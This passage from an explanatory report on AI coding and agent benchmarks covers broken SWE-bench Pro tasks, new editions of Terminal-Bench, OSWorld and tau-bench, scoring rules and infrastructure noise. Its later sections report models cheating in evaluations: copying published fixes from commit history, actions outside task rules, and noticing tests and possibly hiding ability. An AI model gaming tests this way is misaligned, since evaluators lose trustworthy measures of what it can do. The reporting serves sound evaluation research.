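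OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It didn't name a replacement but asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. Scale's page for the benchmark does not mention the audit, although Deng and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the tests might reject valid solutions. A commenter on the LessWrong post had checked the whole public set and considered 15% to 24% of it unsolvable. The commenter reported the problem to Pro's maintainers and got no reply.

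### How a model can score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

If every broken task rejected every solution, the highest possible score on Pro would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks.

Low-coverage tests explain part of the difference, because a model can pass them with incomplete work. They are the main fault in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. A model that passed all of these tasks but no other broken ones would score at most 76.7% or 75.4%, respectively. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

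A model can still pass a strict test if its solution matches the developers' choices, which a strong model may guess from the rest of the code. It may also remember the original fix or find it while working on the task. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after some models copied solutions from the project's commit history, which records past changes to the code. On Verified, Epoch AI prevents this copying by deleting all history after the original issue and blocking network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

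Mythos 5's score of 80.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well it did on the sound tasks, since it could have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of them, depending on how many broken tasks it passed. A separate score on the sound tasks would settle this, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings of SWE-bench. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the faults found, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

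Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure how often SWE-bench Pro's tests give the wrong result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve chose 30 random tasks and ran ten model configurations three times on each. Datacurve then used a language model to judge whether each solution worked. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

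If those rates applied to every model, a model that truly solved a share q of the tasks would score

0.76q + 0.085(1 − q).

GPT-5.5's reported score of 58.6% would then mean it had really solved about 74% of the tasks. But at those rates a perfect model would score only 76%, and Mythos 5 scored higher than that, so the same rates can't apply to every model. Stronger models may be better at matching unstated requirements, or the 30 tasks may not be typical of the benchmark.

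### Keeping tasks private

Private tasks offer the most direct protection against leaks. GPT-5 scored 15.7% on SWE-bench Pro's private commercial set and 25.9% on the public set, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% and 22.7%. The commercial scores could be lower because answers to the public tasks leaked or because the commercial code is harder. Opus 4.1's drop is small enough to be due to chance.

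Pro's held-out set would allow a fairer comparison, because Deng and colleagues designed it to resemble the public set. If a model did much better on the public tasks, leaks would be a likely reason. But Scale says it won't publish held-out results on its public leaderboards.

Private code is also expensive to obtain. Scale bought code from startups, and Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on Real-SWE, 38.8%. Each model configuration attempted every task eight times, which reduces the effect of random variation between attempts. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so the standard error could still be as high as 15 percentage points.

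Another disadvantage is that outsiders can't look for broken tasks. The LessWrong post could identify the faulty "is not one of" test because the test was public. No one outside OpenAI can check Expert-SWE, an internal benchmark on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted.

### Collecting new tasks after training

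Evaluators can also test a model on problems that appeared after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench does this with dated programming problems, and SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live do it with recent GitHub issues. A lower score on the newer problems may mean the model memorised older ones, but the newer problems could also be harder. Comparing several models with different training cutoffs helps to distinguish these explanations.

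A task published in March is safe to use on a model whose training data ends in January, but a model whose data ends in June may have been trained on it. Evaluators therefore have to keep collecting new tasks and run some older models on each batch to tell whether its difficulty has changed.

New GitHub tasks can have the same faults as the old ones, because their tests also come from developers who were checking their own changes. Finding those faults takes a lot of work. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench needed about 5,100 reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks. The engineers in the Pro audit did about 1,430, five for each of the 286 flagged tasks. A regularly updated benchmark would need similar checks for every batch. Investigator agents could reduce this work, but on Pro they found a fifth fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

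### Writing tasks from scratch

When engineers write new tasks for existing software, a model has no published fix to remember or copy, and the engineers can design the tests to fit the instructions. DeepSWE has 113 such tasks in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check what the software does without requiring a particular implementation. The instructions are shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need about five times as much code.

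In Datacurve's comparison, DeepSWE's graders rejected 1.1% of correct solutions and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones, compared with 24% and 8.5% for Pro's. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so an independent test would be more convincing.

When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, the score for Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. In the firm's tests, GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks.

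*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. The median request is 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The graders give partial credit, and some requirements are compulsory.

Pigott checks the graders before testing any models. The reference solution must receive full marks, while the original code and a change that does nothing must receive zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify several other solutions, including alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive ones. This can reveal tests that are too strict, because they reject a valid alternative, or that check too little, because they accept a lazy solution.

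Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 came next with 46.5%, and the other four models scored between 32% and 40%. On 80 of the tasks, no model received full credit in all five of its runs. The scores are low partly because Pigott required the final 100 tasks to be difficult for current models.

Pigott has released only 24 of the tasks and keeps the other 76 private to limit contamination. Writing and checking tasks by hand also tends to keep benchmarks small. With 100 tasks, a score of 65% can have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, compared with less than 2 on Pro's 731 public tasks.

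Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of fixed tests by having a validation agent follow experts' instructions to write tests that suit each submitted solution. The task can then be a short, natural request, without the long list of names and details that Pro gives for its Google Books task. But the agent can make mistakes too, and two models that attempt the same task may face different tests.

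## New editions of benchmarks for terminals, desktops and customer service

OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro after finding how many of their tasks were broken. The maintainers of three other agent benchmarks have instead published new editions under the same names. Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, OSWorld tests desktop computer use, and τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer service. Some of the new editions contain harder tasks, while others only repair the old ones, and these changes affect scores very differently.

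### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 handwritten tasks for agents that type commands into a terminal. In one task, the agent must fit curves to two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of the light that a material scatters. The file lists wavelengths, but scientists usually give the peaks' positions in another unit, wavenumbers. An early agent looked for the peaks at their usual positions without converting the units, so its results were meaningless.

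Each task runs in a container, an isolated computer environment with the necessary software and files. When the agent stops, tests check the final state of the container, so any method that produces the right result should pass. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that the best score four days after the launch was 43.2%, from Claude Opus 4. The company Warp reached 52% a month later.

Some tasks in the first Terminal-Bench depended on websites that kept changing. One asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube's bot defences could defeat a solution that had worked the day before (Merrill and Shaw, 2025, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*). The second edition, released in November 2025, had 89 harder tasks that had gone through much more checking. Even so, users filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months.

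Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to investigate these reports, as they describe in *Benchmarks as Software*. One agent gathers the task's files, past attempts and users' complaints. A second classifies the fault and drafts a repair, and a third runs the reference solution and challenges the diagnosis. The maintainers then decide what to change. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026.

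The agents could not have done this alone. Their reported accuracy implies that they flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their findings helped the maintainers decide which tasks to repair. The agents also flagged 14 of 34 tasks from other benchmarks, and people confirmed faults in 12 of those 14.

Some of the 28 repaired tasks had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions and the tests did not match. For example, one test failed any agent that altered a database file, although the instructions did not forbid this. Twelve tasks had stopped working properly because outside software or websites had changed since the release, and eight allowed too little time, memory or disk space.

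Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, replaced the earlier tasks with 74 harder ones, some involving mechanical designs, musical scores or formal proofs. The best model scored 34.4%. In August, version 4.0 raised the time limit for every task to eight hours, fixed 19 of the tasks and removed eight. The team removed two of these because all the newest models solved them in all five attempts, and two others because their solutions had become public.

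### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (2024) introduced 369 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary desktop programs. In one, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot into a document "where my cursor is located". A setup script opens the document in a word processor and presses the down arrow eight times, which should put the cursor on the ninth line. If the program loaded slowly, the key presses came too early and the cursor was in the wrong place before the agent started.

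The researchers spent over 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before its release, but outside users still reported about 300 problems. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months fixing them.

Changes to websites caused many of the problems. A site that measures internet speed removed the export button that one task required, and other sites began to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab switched some tasks to similar sites and rewrote some graders to check the URL of the page the agent reached instead of the page's layout.

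Other tasks had several valid end states, but the grader accepted only one. A user might ask for two paragraphs in double spacing without saying whether the blank line between them should change too. Another task asks the agent to join two tables without saying what to do with the second header row. The designers had labelled a few tasks impossible, so that the correct response was to say so, but agents then found ways to do them with add-on programs. XLANG Lab usually changed the grader rather than the instructions, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with old ones.

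The best system scored 60.8% on the repaired edition in July 2025, while XLANG Lab put human performance at about 72%. R&D World lists a score of 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview by June 2026. The human figure comes from the original study, and some of the people's failures may have been due to faults that XLANG Lab later fixed, so the scores don't show that the model is better than people at these tasks.

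*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a new set of 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company portal. It has to read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and look up employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

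The designers built their own copies of 31 websites, so the sites change only when a task requires it. They replaced the single pass-or-fail grade with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, met every checkpoint in 20.6% of the new tasks, and its average score with partial credit was 54.8%.

Partial-credit and full-completion scores are easy to confuse. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That is probably a partial-credit score, because the best full-completion score on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, which also covers OSWorld, was 44.3% in October.

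Scoring only full completion can also make small improvements look large. If a task had 27 independent checkpoints, an agent that met each one 95% of the time would complete the task 25% of the time. At 97% per checkpoint, that would rise to 44%. Real checkpoints are not independent, since one early mistake can spoil many of them, but the jump from 20.6% to 44.3% in four months may still reflect fairly modest gains on individual steps.

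### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (2024) tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. The original edition has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In a typical shop task, a customer wants to return a delivered order. The agent has to identify the order, check the returns policy, get the customer's agreement and record the return in the shop's database.

Another language model plays the customer. It receives instructions that the agent can't see, including the customer's identity, goal and preferences. The creators tried to write these instructions so that the rules allow only one correct outcome. After the conversation, the grader compares the database with that outcome and searches the agent's replies for any information the customer needed. It can therefore miss some rule violations, such as recording a return without first asking the customer to confirm,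 because the database is still correct.

A simulated customer makes the test cheap to repeat, but the customer can make mistakes. If it omits a preference or accepts an alternative that its instructions rule out, an agent that serves it properly will leave the database in a state that is scored as wrong. Running each task several times would average out occasional mistakes of this kind, but it wouldn't help if the simulated customers were consistently clearer or more patient than real ones.

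Two teams have examined this problem on τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how simulated customers' behaviour diverged from that of human customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. A high score on τ-bench is therefore good evidence that an agent can serve the simulated customer, but weaker evidence that it can serve real customers.

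The later editions mostly add new kinds of work. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added technical support for a telecoms company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the agent and the customer can use tools in these tasks, so the agent has to guide the customer as well as act. τ³-bench followed in March 2026, adding spoken conversations and banking tasks that require searching a large collection of documents. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, found that voice agents often fail at the start of a call. If the agent mishears the name or email address it needs to verify the customer, it can't go any further. τ³-bench also fixed many of the older airline, shop and telecoms tasks.

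### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

τ-bench had a more basic fault as well, in that it counted empty responses as successes. Yuxuan Zhu, Tengjun Jin and colleagues reported this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, where they introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

The fault arises because the grader checks the final state of the database. When a customer asks for something that the rules forbid, the right outcome is usually an unchanged database. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes unless the task also requires it to give the customer some information. If 15 of the 50 airline tasks were like this, an agent that did nothing would score 30%.

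Zhu and colleagues compiled the checklist from their own experience of building benchmarks, a survey of good practice, and faults that others had reported. It covers two requirements. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. The tasks that relied on a vanished export button failed this requirement. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded, and τ-bench failed this requirement.

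"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" found that faults in task setup or scoring can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to make a true score of 20% look like 40%. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, reduced that benchmark's overestimate of performance by a third.

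Later benchmarks have adopted some of these safeguards. According to Snorkel AI's post *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), every Terminal-Bench task must now pass a check in which the reference solution scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. Reviewers also tell agents to cheat on each task, to expose weaknesses in the grader. The newer edition of τ-bench is safer to cite because of the repairs made in March 2026.

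After the tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0 had passed these checks, Snorkel AI's Justin Bauer looked again at the hardest ones and found that a few were still impossible as written. In some, the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed.

### Comparing scores from different editions

The table gives full-completion scores for OSWorld 2.0. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the launch score is that of the best model available in August.

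| Edition | Launch | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 43.2% | 52% (June 2025) | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 83.4% | 87.4% (September 2026) | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | July 2026 | 34.4% | 42.7% (by October 2026) | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | August 2026 | 53.9% | 64.8% (October 2026) | 2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 | 60.8% | 85.4% (June 2026) | 11 |
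| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% | 44.3% (October 2026) | 4 |

The Terminal-Bench scores come from the maintainers' leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives a slightly higher best score of 67.2%, for Kimi K3.1 Pro in late November, but the firm runs its own tests and its setup may differ. The table leaves out τ-bench because its domains work more like separate benchmarks. For instance, Artificial Analysis lists telecoms from the second edition and banking from the third as separate tests.

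Each row can show progress, but the rows don't form a series. Agents did not get worse between May and July 2026, when the best Terminal-Bench score fell from 83% to 34%. To see what a new edition changes, we can compare the same models on each one:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
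| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The harder tasks in version 3.0 lowered every score by 50 points or more and spread the models out. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on 3.0. Much of that increase is expected, because gaps usually widen as scores move away from the ceiling. But the ratio of Fable 5's odds of passing a task to Opus 4.8's also rose, from 1.4 to 1.9, and it would have stayed about the same if the tasks had only become harder. The new tasks may separate strong models better or happen to suit Fable 5, and with only 74 of them, chance could also have played a part.

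Harder tasks can make progress look faster. Between Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, the score rose by 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 13.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Both comparisons use the same two models, so the difference comes from the tests.

Repairing faults has a smaller effect if evaluators re-test the older models. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both 2.0 and 2.1, and the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958. The line that best fits their results is

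new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score,

with both scores in percent. An agent at 60% would therefore rise to about 64.5%. A gap of 40 points between an early agent and a later one would become 41.6, so progress over the same period would look only 4% faster. It looks faster at all because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones, which weak agents rarely solve even when the grader is fair. Fixing a grader that rewards doing nothing would also widen the gap, by taking undeserved passes away from the weakest agents.

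Some scores changed much more than the average, though. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the repairs, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), while GPT-5.5 rose only from 82.0% to 83.4%. Someone who compared Opus 4.6's old score with a newer Claude model's score on 2.1 would mistake those 12 points for progress.

Version 4.0 is harder to interpret because it combined repairs, longer time limits and task removals. Removing tasks that every model solves lowers scores slightly, while the other changes mostly raise them. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 42.7% of 74 tasks to 53.9% of 66, so it passed about four more tasks even though the set had eight fewer.

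The change of edition also makes the gain since July look larger than it is. The record rose by 30 points, from 34.4% on version 3.0 to 64.8% on 4.0. But Fable 5, one of the models tested at the launch of 3.0, scores 44.5% on 4.0. Measured on 4.0 alone, the gain over the July models is about 20 points, so a third of the apparent progress came from changing the test.

Re-testing old models after every benchmark change is expensive. On Snorkel AI's copy of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, the 22 runs with listed costs total about $80,000. The Terminal-Bench team now uses version numbers to show when re-testing is necessary. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed, so evaluators must run the models again. A change in the second number means only the graders have changed, so evaluators can regrade saved work. Version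 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but revised graders.

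## How budgets, tools and shortcuts change a score

When the Terminal-Bench team raised the benchmark's time limits, it had to run every model again, because a score depends on the working conditions as well as the model. Those conditions include the scaffold, the limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts and the computer the agent uses. The same GPT-5 model, for example, rose from 25.9% to 41.8% on SWE-Bench Pro because it had a larger budget.

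Evaluators don't always run the same tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical problems. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

### One attempt or several

The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt. Best-of-k scoring, or pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 30% chance per attempt would score 83% with five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵).

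Repeated attempts usually raise a score less than they would if each attempt were independent, because agents tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time. If an agent always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has a 50% chance on the rest, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@5 is 66%. METR found roughly this pattern of pass rates for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same pass@1, but a pass@5 of 97%.

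Best-of-k is a fair measure when the user could also tell which attempt had succeeded. Someone who wants a computer-checked proof can make 100 attempts and keep one the checker accepts. A developer who asks for five versions of a bug fix has no hidden tests to pick the right one, and choosing at random gives the same success rate as pass@1. A fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts and counts the cost of all of them.

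For work that must succeed every time, such as customer service, Anthropic recommends pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. The imaginary agent's pass^5 is 34%, so its score could be 34%, 50% or 66% depending on the scoring rule.

Averaging repeated runs makes a score more reliable even when the evaluator reports only pass@1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at the setting meant to make a model's output least random. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores from two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. Averaging six runs would cut the standard deviation to about 0.6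 points.

### How METR prepares and checks its runs

METR adjusts its scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, because tuning it on the main tasks could overfit it to them and inflate the score. At this stage, METR also fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each main task, limiting the tokens and time for each run.

After an evaluation, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. One way is to plot the score the agent would have had at each smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the curve levels off well before the limit, a larger budget would probably add little. A sudden rise near the limit suggests that the agent was rushing to submit its work.

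METR used such a plot to compare scaffolds. Many people suspect that METR underestimates models by using its own general-purpose scaffolds instead of the coding products that AI companies have built. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result. It also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before running the best one.

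METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The curve for Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

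Companies design these products for people who check in on the work, which may explain why the products had no advantage in a fully automatic test. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. This comparison covered only two models, and METR's versions of the products were a little rough, but its earlier tests with a few other models also found no major improvement. A bad scaffold can still lower a score a lot, as the 29.8-point gap on SWE-bench Verified showed, but competent scaffolds seem to give similar results.

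### Memory limits and crashed runs

The computer that runs a test can change a score by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of system errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

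Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. Tripling the recommended resources cut system errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Overall, the success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

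The extra memory allowed solutions that couldn't work before. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher.

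The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched the setups. It suggests giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two levels don't differ measurably.

### How often models cheat, and how to score it

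More time, memory and internet access can help a model complete a task, but they also give it more chances to take shortcuts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, counting any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

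These are rates of detected attempts, so the true rates may be higher. AISI's staff also read the transcripts and know of no successful cheating in the results they reported, so these rates don't imply that the published scores are wrong. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the differences between models depend largely on how companies train them.

Asking the models is not a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Yet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Reading the reasoning will therefore catch some cases, but how many probably depends on the model and the task.

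Even when evaluators detect cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
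| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time. METR normally counts the runs as failures, but this underrates a model that could have solved the tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

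METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That may be a sensible judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

A better solution is to remove the shortcut and run the tasks again. Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model, did this with SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in the standard setup. An automatic auditor judged that the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the score fell to 73.0%.

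If the auditor was right, counting those successes as failures would have given a score of only 32%. The model could evidently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up, so METR's normal rule can greatly understate the ability of a model that cheats when it doesn't need to.

### What unnoticed cheating does to a trend

If cheating raised every model's score by the same amount, it would have little effect on the apparent pace of progress. But it can grow from one model to the next. Jain also tested three generations of Claude Opus, each at maximum reasoning effort, on a SWE-bench edition that covers several programming languages:

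| Model | Standard setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

The gain over the three generations was 14.8 points in the standard setup but only 6.0 in the restricted one, about 60% smaller.

The restricted setup also blocked most of the internet, which could hinder honest work such as reading documentation. This probably explains little of the difference, since Opus 4.6 lost only 0.3 points. However, the loss did not grow from GPT-5.4 (3.8 points) to GPT-5.5 (3.4 points), so unnoticed cheating would distort comparisons between companies as well as trends over time.

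Weaker restrictions can also exaggerate the value of a larger budget. Raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 9.3 points in the standard setup but 4.2 in the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent benefit depended on the weaker restrictions.

Instructions also affect how often models try to cheat. Cursor found more attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping, and METR believes the wording of tasks and scaffold prompts can affect the rate. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same tasks could therefore find different amounts of cheating.

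### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes notice that they are in an evaluation. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and MIRI's survey cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 being aware that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug, which the agent couldn't reproduce because the test computer had a newer, fixed version of the program. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the fix.

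In that case, a model that recognises the test could score higher without being any better at coding, or lower if it chose to hide what it can do. An agent that doesn't recognise the test could also score lower, because it may stop before finishing the work and wait for a user to reply.

None of these observations shows how many points a model gains or loses by recognizing that a task is a test. Jain's restricted scores don't isolate this effect, because blocking access to answers doesn't remove the clues that the task is a test. A fall in detected cheating wouldn't be conclusive either. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

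### The falling cost of a given score

The highest score on a benchmark shows what the best model can do, often at great expense. Progress also lowers the cost of reaching a given score. Epoch AI estimates that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games.

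Epoch AI sets a target score and finds, for each date, the lowest cost at which any available model reaches it. The search covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets (Zhu, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence*). A model with a higher price per token can still be the cheapest if it needs far fewer tokens. The cost of reaching a given score typically fell by 47% per quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of the original, a 13-fold reduction.

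In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. This is much faster than the average because costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Perhaps this is because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

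Costs can also fall unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Savings can come from using fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold at an annual rate.

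Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that evaluation costs on an index from Artificial Analysis fell 73-fold a year. Zhu adjusted list prices across the market for the models' capability and found that they fell only about 40% a year, with an interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches the target.

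I would be cautious about applying the 13-fold figure to agents, since none of Epoch AI's five benchmarks tests software work. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test its estimate. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses.

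Publishing the cost with each score would at least let readers see whether a record came from a better model or a larger budget. If the cost per attempt falls 13-fold, an evaluator can make 13 attempts for the price of one. For an agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, this raises the score at a fixed budget from 10% to 75%, provided a program can recognise success, even though the agent is no better on a single attempt.

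The cost of checking attempts can also change which model is cheaper to use. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $0.20 and succeeds 40% of the time. If checking is free and attempts are independent, each success costs an average of $1.25 with the first model and $0.50 with the second. If checking each attempt takes $2 of a person's time, the averages rise to $3.75 and $5.50, so the first model becomes cheaper.

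## Optimisation tasks whose score has no maximum

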